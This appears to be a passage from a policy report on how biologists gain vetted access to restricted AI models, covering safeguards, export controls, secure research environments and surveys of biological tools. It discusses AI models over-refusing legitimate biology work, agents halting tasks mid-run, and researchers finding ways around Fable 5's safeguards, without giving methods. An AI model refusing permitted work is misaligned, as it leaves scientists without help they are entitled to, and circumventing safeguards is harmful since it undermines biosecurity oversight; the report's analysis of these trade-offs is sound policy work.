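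On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap is small when averaged over all the sciences, but it would be much larger for a virologist's work because the safeguards are aimed at that field.

Opus 5.5, the newest Opus model, scored 82.6% in protein design with its safeguards off, close behind Mythos 5.2 at 85.1%. Sending blocked questions to another model protects very little if that model is nearly as capable as the one that blocked them. Anthropic has therefore put stronger safeguards on Opus 5.5, and biologists who relied on Opus as their unrestricted option are losing it.

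### Which account opens what

Both companies also give large numbers of scientists free or cheap accounts, which are easy to confuse with the vetted ones. In December 2026 the main routes were these:

| Programme | Who may apply | What a biologist gets |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Eligible researchers worldwide | OpenAI's general models, free |
| OpenAI special access | Select institutions with a service agreement | Fuller answers in dual-use areas |
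| GPT-Rosalind trusted access | Organisations worldwide with a business agreement | The life sciences model, for approved users |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | The same model, sponsored |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified teams worldwide with a defensive project | The same model, free |
| Claude Team plan for scientists | Heads of academic or non-profit research groups, with their teams | Opus models for biology and chemistry |
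| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists at vetted organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards |

The companies publish much better data on their general programmes than on their vetted ones. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports that the first wave of its free programme received more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 people, and that the first 10,000 were chosen by lottery. In November OpenAI raised the target to 200,000 researchers, according to *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. Anthropic opened 10,000 places on its own plan. It also offers up to $50,000 in credits per project through AI for Science. That programme has supported hundreds of projects, according to Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026).

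The launch announcements for GPT-Rosalind and Mythos name some partners or mention "first participants" but give no total, so outsiders can't tell whether a few dozen or a few thousand university scientists have access to the strongest biological abilities. The companies could publish the number of approved institutions, rejections and suspended accounts without helping an attacker. Health-data TREs already publish more detail than this about their projects.

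Biologists have to do more than prove they are scientists to get the restricted abilities. A professor of virology can pass Anthropic's check on heads of research groups, add her whole team to the plan and still be limited to Opus, because that check establishes only that she qualifies for the price. She has to apply separately to the verification programme. Anthropic also doesn't give access to non-public models through AI for Science, even though applicants to that programme go through biosecurity screening.

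### Complaints and closed accounts

Scientists and other users complained as soon as Fable 5 came out. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash in June when people learned that the model would redirect some questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) writes that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

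An interrupted session can disrupt research more than a refused question does. A researcher may start an AI agent on a long analysis and return hours later to find that it stopped at the third step because one file mentioned a toxin. She then has to restart with another model, which may handle the earlier steps differently and make the result harder to reproduce.

Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. OpenAI also acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with good aims. The companies and the scientists agree that the filters block legitimate work, but disagree about how much of it is worth blocking to prevent a catastrophe that may never be attempted. Neither side has good figures, because the companies can't be sure how many of the users their classifiers flag meant harm,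 and scientists know about their own blocked questions but can't see the dangerous ones.

Vetted access should ease this conflict, because a company can loosen the filters for a known virologist without loosening them for everyone else. It works only if she can get access quickly. Anthropic blocked most biology in June and reported its first verified life scientists around the end of the summer, so for months most biologists faced the restrictions without vetted access. A company that plans to block a field at launch should open that field's verification programme the same day.

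Companies can close accounts as well as have their models refuse single requests. On 10 September, Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reported that Anthropic had cut off a group of researchers whose behaviour raised alarms. This is one of the few public cases in which a provider monitoring a hosted model acted on suspected weapons work, and it supports the idea that providers can notice a worrying pattern and end access.

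The case is weaker evidence that the monitoring is accurate, because the account comes from Anthropic and the suspicion was of "possible" weapons research. The company may have interrupted a real threat, or it may have shut out scientists doing alarming but legitimate work, as a vaccine laboratory might. A university TRE that suspended a researcher would normally have to explain the decision to her employer and probably to her head of department, who could say what the project was for. Companies should offer a similar check, such as a review by outside biosecurity experts who can see the conversations under a duty of confidentiality.

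### One laboratory question, six models

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026), a small comparison by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, suggests what researchers may do when a company's model refuses them. Constantinides and Quick put one question to two Claude models and four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Quick, a molecular biologist, wrote the question, which concerned a soap-like substance that laboratories use to remove human cells from patients' samples so that they can detect the microbes more easily.

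Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, and all four open-weight models answered. Quick graded the answers for accuracy and critical analysis. Opus 5 scored 75%, while two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85% at maximum effort. Factual accuracy was high throughout, and the models differed mostly in how well they dealt with conflicting studies.

The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that, in this example, open models gave answers as good as Opus 5's in less time and for a few pennies. All the open models cost less than Opus 5's $2.15, but Kimi K3 cost up to 99 cents and took as long as 27 minutes, compared with about seven for Opus 5. The two 85% grades came from runs at maximum effort, whereas Opus 5 ran at the "high" setting. At "high", Kimi K3 matched Opus 5 and the other three scored lower.

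A single question shows only that Opus 5.5 refused a harmless request at least once. One refusal in one try is consistent with a true refusal rate anywhere from under 3% to 100%. If the test had included 100 such questions and Opus had refused 10, the plausible range would have narrowed to roughly 5–18%. Repeating the same question matters too, because Constantinides has found Claude's safeguards erratic. He writes that in one week Opus refused a question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

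The grades are also one expert's judgement of answers to a question he wrote, and the paper doesn't report hiding the models' names from him. A better study would use questions from many laboratories, run each several times and have several experts grade the answers blind. It would also include questions that a model should refuse, because without them a model with no safeguards would get the best score.

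For the same reason, the comparison doesn't show whether open-weight models would help an attacker as much as Mythos could. Anthropic argues that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities they could not find anywhere else, and asking about a routine laboratory method can't test that claim. The result suggests that blocking routine questions adds little safety, since anyone can immediately take them to another model. Blocking may even reduce safety slightly, because the scientist moves from a service that monitors requests to one that may not.

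A university could give a scientist a better option by running an open-weight model inside its TRE. She would get her answer, her unpublished data would stay on the university's machines, and the TRE would log her questions. This would not replace Mythos or GPT-Rosalind for work that needs their full capabilities.

### The export controls of June 2026

University scientists who rely on a company for access to a model also depend on the government that regulates the company. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in early June 2026. Amazon researchers then described ways to get around Fable 5's safeguards. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the resulting concerns led to restrictions on both models under US export controls, which limit what American companies may supply abroad.

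Anthropic suspended access for US as well as foreign users. US organisations that had been using Mythos 5 had to wait for the government's approval to get it back. Anthropic worked with Amazon and US authorities on a better safety classifier and other protections, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 then returned worldwide, while Mythos 5 returned only for an initial group of approved US organisations. Anthropic continued talks about admitting more. The episode lasted at most about three weeks.

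Most biologists probably lost little during those weeks, because Fable 5 was already sending nearly all their questions to an older model. The selected biology researchers with access to Mythos 5 lost much more, and any outside the United States were not in the first group to regain it. The US government had a serious reason to act, because a published way around the safeguards could have turned Fable 5 into an unrestricted Mythos for anyone who used it. But blocking both models also cut off vetted users, for whom the weakness in Fable's filters mattered much less.

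A week later the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee published a report on Britain's access to important technologies. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) says the committee warned that other countries could cut British scientists off from AI, quantum computing and space technology because Britain lacks enough capability of its own. The committee urged ministers to explain how Britain would depend less on foreign companies and governments for important AI systems, and called for an overarching plan.

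Later developments support the committee's concern. In September, Mythos 5.1 was again limited to US organisations, and Anthropic was working with the US government on when to admit foreign ones. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind available worldwide that month, but in October it reserved the Academic Plan for American universities. Even the AI Biosecurity Lab that the British government announced in October will rely on OpenAI and Anthropic for its trusted access.

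A British TRE can't host the American models, but it can store open-weight ones, which keep working whatever a company or government later decides. Before starting a long project that uses a vetted account, a laboratory should test at least one open-weight model on its own tasks to learn which parts of the work could continue if the account closed.

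## What developers, researchers and surveys report about costs and coverage

A university that runs its own TRE depends less on companies, but it has to pay for hosting, vetting and legal work itself. The most detailed account of that work comes from interviews that Carter and Butchello conducted for NTI's framework of access tiers for biological models. They began with six interviews with developers and funders who had managed access to biological data, models or tools, or had considered doing so. They then interviewed 15 more people about an early version of the framework and collected comments on a full draft at an online workshop on 24 September 2025.

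### Six case studies

Carter and Butchello describe the six organisations without naming them.

| Organisation | What it holds | Managed access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small international organisation | A tool and data for testing the screening of DNA orders | Planned | Staff time and legal fees |
| Small foundation | Datasets for training biological models | In use | Licences that suit every contributor |
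| US national laboratory | Data and models for biodefence | In use | Scientists' strong preference for openness |
| International vaccine collaboration | Virus data and models | In development | Governance across many countries |
| Funder and developer | Models for research on health and disease | In development | Lack of guidance on judging risk |
| Second US national laboratory | A detailed model of epidemics in the United States | In use | Publishing the results |

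Only three of the six had a working system, and the foundation's system was mainly meant to let scientists who contribute data publish first. Carter and Butchello report no attempted misuse that any of the systems stopped or missed. The case studies therefore show what managing access involves, but not how much harm it prevents.

The interviews also record the experience of people who grant access rather than people who apply for it. Carter and Butchello name 30 participants across the whole project but don't explain how they chose them. Eight work at universities. Six work at RAND, RAND Europe or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. These organisations produced the risk index from which the framework takes its misuse scenarios. Another participant works for Sentinel Bio, which paid for the study. None is listed with an institution in Africa, Asia or Latin America.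 The interviews are useful for identifying the kinds of problem that arise, but they can't reliably show how common those problems are.

### What managing access cost

Carter and Butchello give no sums or hours. The foundation's staff spent a lot of time and money on lawyers because contributors of data wanted different terms and no standard licence existed. The foundation still pays hosting fees, and its staff check that users comply with each contributor's conditions and worry about legal liability. The small international organisation had spent staff time before admitting anyone. It expected to spend more on checking each user, and to need legal advice on user agreements and export controls.

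The national laboratories had none of these problems because they already employed lawyers, computing staff and people who vet visitors. A university laboratory is more like the foundation. If it receives 200 applications a year and spends an hour and a half on each, the work takes 300 hours, about a fifth of one person's working year. A postdoctoral researcher might manage this while her grant lasts, but applications will continue after she leaves. Carter and Butchello warn that high staff turnover could make even a simple check of email addresses and affiliations hard to maintain.

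Much of the cost is the same for 50 users as for 5,000, which is a good reason to share a platform. Interviewees warned that a shared platform would still be expensive, because someone has to pay for computing, maintain the software and help users. Secure computing adds the costs of idle processors and specialist staff.

### What worked

The foundation vetted users cheaply by working mostly with people it already knew. These users asked for access by email and received a password and a key for downloading data.

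The first national laboratory matched its controls to what each resource could do. It published some datasets and tools in full and planned to share its AI design systems with vetted collaborators. Users of the systems that link models to laboratory experiments had to work on site under supervision.

The group with the epidemic model never shares it. When a federal agency asks about a scenario, the group runs the model and explains the results in a series of briefings. This arrangement is stricter than most TREs because experts see every request and no outsider uses the model directly. It would suit a university's most dangerous models, although it allows few users. The epidemic model also needs so much computing that runs have become a bottleneck.

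This group also had clear instructions from its government sponsor to restrict access, and believed the decision would have been much harder without them. The other organisations mostly judged biosecurity risk case by case with little guidance. If a funder stated at the start of a grant whether the resulting model must stay in a TRE, the researchers would not face a difficult decision later.

### Credit for models that stay closed

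In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a University of Virginia academic objects that academics have a reason to avoid this work when promotion committees reward open code and weights. He adds that it took years to persuade committees to value open-source software at all. He also worries about the cost of maintaining a hosted model for years, given that academic laboratories do most of the latest development.

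Journals' demands for openness are another obstacle. Several of NTI's interviewees had to negotiate with publishers over what to release, and only a few journals would accept results from the epidemic model unless the model was openly accessible.

In practice, biologists are less open than these rules suggest. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, found that about 58% came with open code for running them but only 23% with open weights. Universities built most of the models. Many academics evidently publish papers about models without releasing the weights, so a rule that kept a few dangerous models in a TRE would change little for them, though it would matter more to a young scientist whose reputation rests on a widely used model.

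Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. This would help pay for hosting only if the funding outlasts the original grant. A shared platform could also count a model's users and the projects it supported, which a promotion committee could reward.

### Who looks legitimate

Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy are often biased towards rich, established institutions, particularly against newer ones in poorer countries. For instance, a virologist at a new public health laboratory in Uganda might apply to use a restricted model from a personal email address because her laboratory's server is unreliable. If she has published little and the person checking her application has never heard of her employer, she might struggle to pass a check that a doctoral student at Oxford could pass in minutes.

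Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria for such applicants, and one wanted a person to judge each case instead of relying on automated checks. Participants in CEPI's Nairobi workshop similarly asked for attention to local context. But judging each case takes staff time, which small organisations lack, and an overworked reviewer is likely to favour names they recognise. The foundation's method cost little because it relied on already knowing the applicants, so it would exclude anyone the foundation didn't know.

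One way round this is to have a body that already knows the institutions vet them. A regional public health network could confirm once that the Ugandan laboratory is real and does relevant work, and the laboratory's scientists would then only have to prove their identities. Carter and Butchello suggest something similar for platforms built around a common funder or collaboration, where membership counts as evidence of legitimacy. That would help a scientist with a grant from the right funder, but not one without a grant.

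Some applicants may distrust the people checking them. Interviewees thought that scientists from other countries might have difficulty taking part in a platform run by the US government. One said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. A TRE should therefore limit who can see its list of users and projects, including within the government that funds it.

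### Hosted access for scientists without computers

Managed access can also let more scientists use a model. Carter and Butchello point out that an open model is not necessarily accessible. The genome model Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, which at two bytes each would fill the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100 processor, leaving none for running the model. A biologist without such a processor may download the weights but can't easily run them. With hosted access, she needs only a web browser, and the provider maintains the software. Several interviewees cited Galaxy, a web platform for biological data analysis, as an example of how hosted access widens use.

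The argument is strongest for the largest models. Epoch AI found that most biological models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and many of these run on modest equipment. Lack of technical skill is also becoming a smaller obstacle. Teran (2026) reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that AI coding agents have made the code of biological tools easier to use, though interviewees told her that the agents' safeguards often restrict legitimate work.

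It is also a better argument for a hosted service than for a TRE. A service that answers simple queries can admit thousands of people after a basic check, whereas a TRE workspace usually requires a contract, training and an approved project. A university could offer both, with hosted queries for most users and workspaces for the few who need to retrain or examine the model. The Ugandan virologist would have to complete the harder application only if her research required a workspace.

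### Slow decisions and appeals

Delays hurt some researchers much more than others. SecureLab usually takes three months to process a well-prepared application, which is a twelfth of a three-year doctorate but half of a six-month visiting post. Unlike a laboratory responding to an outbreak, a student can analyse other data while she waits.

There is little evidence on how long scientists wait for restricted biological models, because Carter and Butchello report no waiting times or refusal rates. Their framework also has no deadline for decisions and no appeal process. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal for pathogen data is better on both counts, since it includes a guaranteed review time and an independent appeal body.

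Appeals matter because a committee has a reason to be too strict. If it admits someone who misuses a model, the mistake will become widely known, but probably only the scientist will know if it refuses an honest one. Without appeals, committee members can protect themselves by refusing anyone who seems unusual.

An appeal can work only if the committee tells the applicant why it refused. It may need to withhold some details, such as a warning from the security services, but it could show those to an independent reviewer. A TRE should also publish its typical waiting time and its refusal rates by country and type of institution, which would show whether the flexible criteria were working.

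### Academic freedom

Machiko Kanetake, a professor of international law at the University of Amsterdam, argues that security rules can spread beyond their original purpose. *Why research security must also protect academic freedom* (Asser Institute, 2026) summarises her inaugural lecture of 16 October. Her main example was export controls, which can cover knowledge as well as goods. Governments increasingly use research security both to keep dangerous technology out of the wrong hands and to protect economic competitiveness. She wants universities to carry out restrictions but also to question them where necessary.

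Export controls can affect whom a university hires. A Dutch laboratory may have to consider them before hiring a postdoctoral researcher from outside the EU for a project involving controlled items. But Hell's *How should we deal with technologies that can both help and destroy* quotes Kanetake as saying that the main issue is usually that researchers from certain backgrounds don't apply, or that recruiters hesitate to take them even when the law would allow it.

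The same thing could easily happen in a TRE, although Kanetake was not discussing TREs and gave no figures. A committee told to admit only "legitimate" users might start to treat nationality as a sign of risk. Its rules should limit it to asking whether the applicant is likely to misuse the model or let someone else do so. Whether her work might help a foreign competitor is a separate question, which a biosecurity committee has no special ability to answer.

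A TRE might also make a university more willing to employ such researchers. A professor who would hesitate to give a new colleague a copy of the weights could let her use them in a workspace that blocks copying. Export controls might still require a licence, but the professor would have less reason to be more restrictive than the law requires.

### Counting models

The value of a TRE also depends on how many dangerous models are already public. Three surveys provide some evidence on this, although each measured something different.

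*Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers 480 models, 383 from an earlier Epoch AI database and 97 from review articles. It assesses openness only for the 383, based on whether the developers had released the weights and the training code.

For its newer survey, Epoch AI used language models to screen about 34,000 papers and extract details of the 1,196 models. It counted any documented safeguard, such as filtering outputs, limiting who may use the model or removing dangerous training data, but did not test whether the safeguard worked. Staff checked every model that appeared to have a safeguard but did not systematically check the others, so the survey may have missed some safeguards.

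*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how RAND Europe and CLTR selected and scored the tools in their risk index. They found 1,131 tools in eight categories, from protein engineering to vaccine design, and shortlisted 367 with potentially advanced abilities. From these, they chose 57 that covered a range of tasks and designs. They scored each tool on the abilities that someone could misuse, its maturity and its availability, then used the combined score to place it in one of three groups. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* calls the group of highest concern "Red".

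| Finding | Share | Models assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training code both open | 15.1% | 383, by Ruiz Serra and colleagues |
| Weights and training code both closed | 7.6% | The same 383 |
| No information about either | 47.3% | The same 383 |
| Weights open | 23% | 1,196, by Epoch AI |
| Any documented safeguard | 3.2% | The same 1,196 |
| Highest concern ("Red") | 23%, or 13 tools | 57, by RAND Europe and CLTR |
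| Some concern ("Amber") | 26%, or 15 tools | The same 57 |

The openness of 47.3% of the models was unknown, and some of these may be easy to download. Among the rest, about 29% were fully open and 14% were fully closed.

The share of models with safeguards is low partly because the survey includes harmless models, which need none. More than half of the models with safeguards were general language models from leading AI companies. Without those, the share falls to 1.4%, or about 17 models. A figure covering only models that someone could misuse would be more useful.

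The 23% of tools rated Red can't be generalized to all biological AI, because the team deliberately chose advanced tools. Chan and colleagues reported that 61.5% of the Red tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source. This share may overstate the link between danger and openness, because availability was part of the score. Of two tools with the same abilities, the open one would presumably have been more likely to be rated Red.

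The surveys are not independent. Ruiz Serra and colleagues took most of their models from Epoch AI. Epoch AI adapted its categories from the risk index and got its first search terms from RAND Europe and CLTR. Sentinel Bio paid for both Epoch AI's survey and the NTI study. If the search terms overlooked some kind of model, more than one survey may have missed it, though this overlap doesn't make the counts wrong.

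A university can't look up whether its own model is Red because the index doesn't disclose which tools its authors assessed, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. That is sensible, since a public list would help attackers find risky tools. RAND is developing a calculator for developers to estimate the risk of their own models, but it will not certify that a model is safe.

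### When a comparable model is already public

Of the 13 Red tools, a TRE could contain at most the five that are not fully open source, and only if their developers agreed. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that drug and biotech companies already restrict access to many of their tools and data. She was more concerned about open ones, including those from universities, but said AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. If so, many of the models that most need a TRE don't exist yet.

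Keeping the weights in a TRE achieves little if the developers publish everything needed to rebuild the model. Epoch AI found that 46% of models had open training data and 28% had open training code. The smallest reported training runs used about as much computing as one graphics processor can do in a day. A competent person could rebuild such a model over a weekend. The TRE's reviewers should therefore look at the code, data and weights together before the team publishes any of them.

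Other developers may also release something similar. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed general-purpose models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones. AI agents may also narrow the gap for specialised models. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that advanced AI systems may increasingly be able to approximate some functions of restricted biological tools using published research and open software.

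A TRE is most useful for a model that learned something important from data nobody else has. About one in five models in Epoch AI's survey was a retrained version of an existing model. The most common starting point was ESM-2, a public protein model, which developers had adapted 58 times. If a university retrains ESM-2 on its own unpublished measurements of how a virus escapes immunity, a TRE can protect what the model learned from those measurements, but not ESM-2 itself, which is already public.

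How long that protection lasts depends on whether public models can learn the same thing without the measurements. Teran reports that large biological models still predict the effects of viral mutations poorly, and that specialised tools do better on particular tasks. But Evo 2 improved at predicting immune escape after retraining on viral genomes, which are mostly public.

A university that compares its model with the best public ones would have to repeat the comparison regularly, because the field changes quickly. Most of the 57 tools in the risk index appeared in the 18 months before the research, and their developers worked in 24 countries. A model that was unique when it entered the TRE might have several public equivalents two years later. The reviewers could then release it, which would free staff and processors for models that still need protection. But they should keep the original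 measurements in the TRE, because someone could use them to improve the newer public models.
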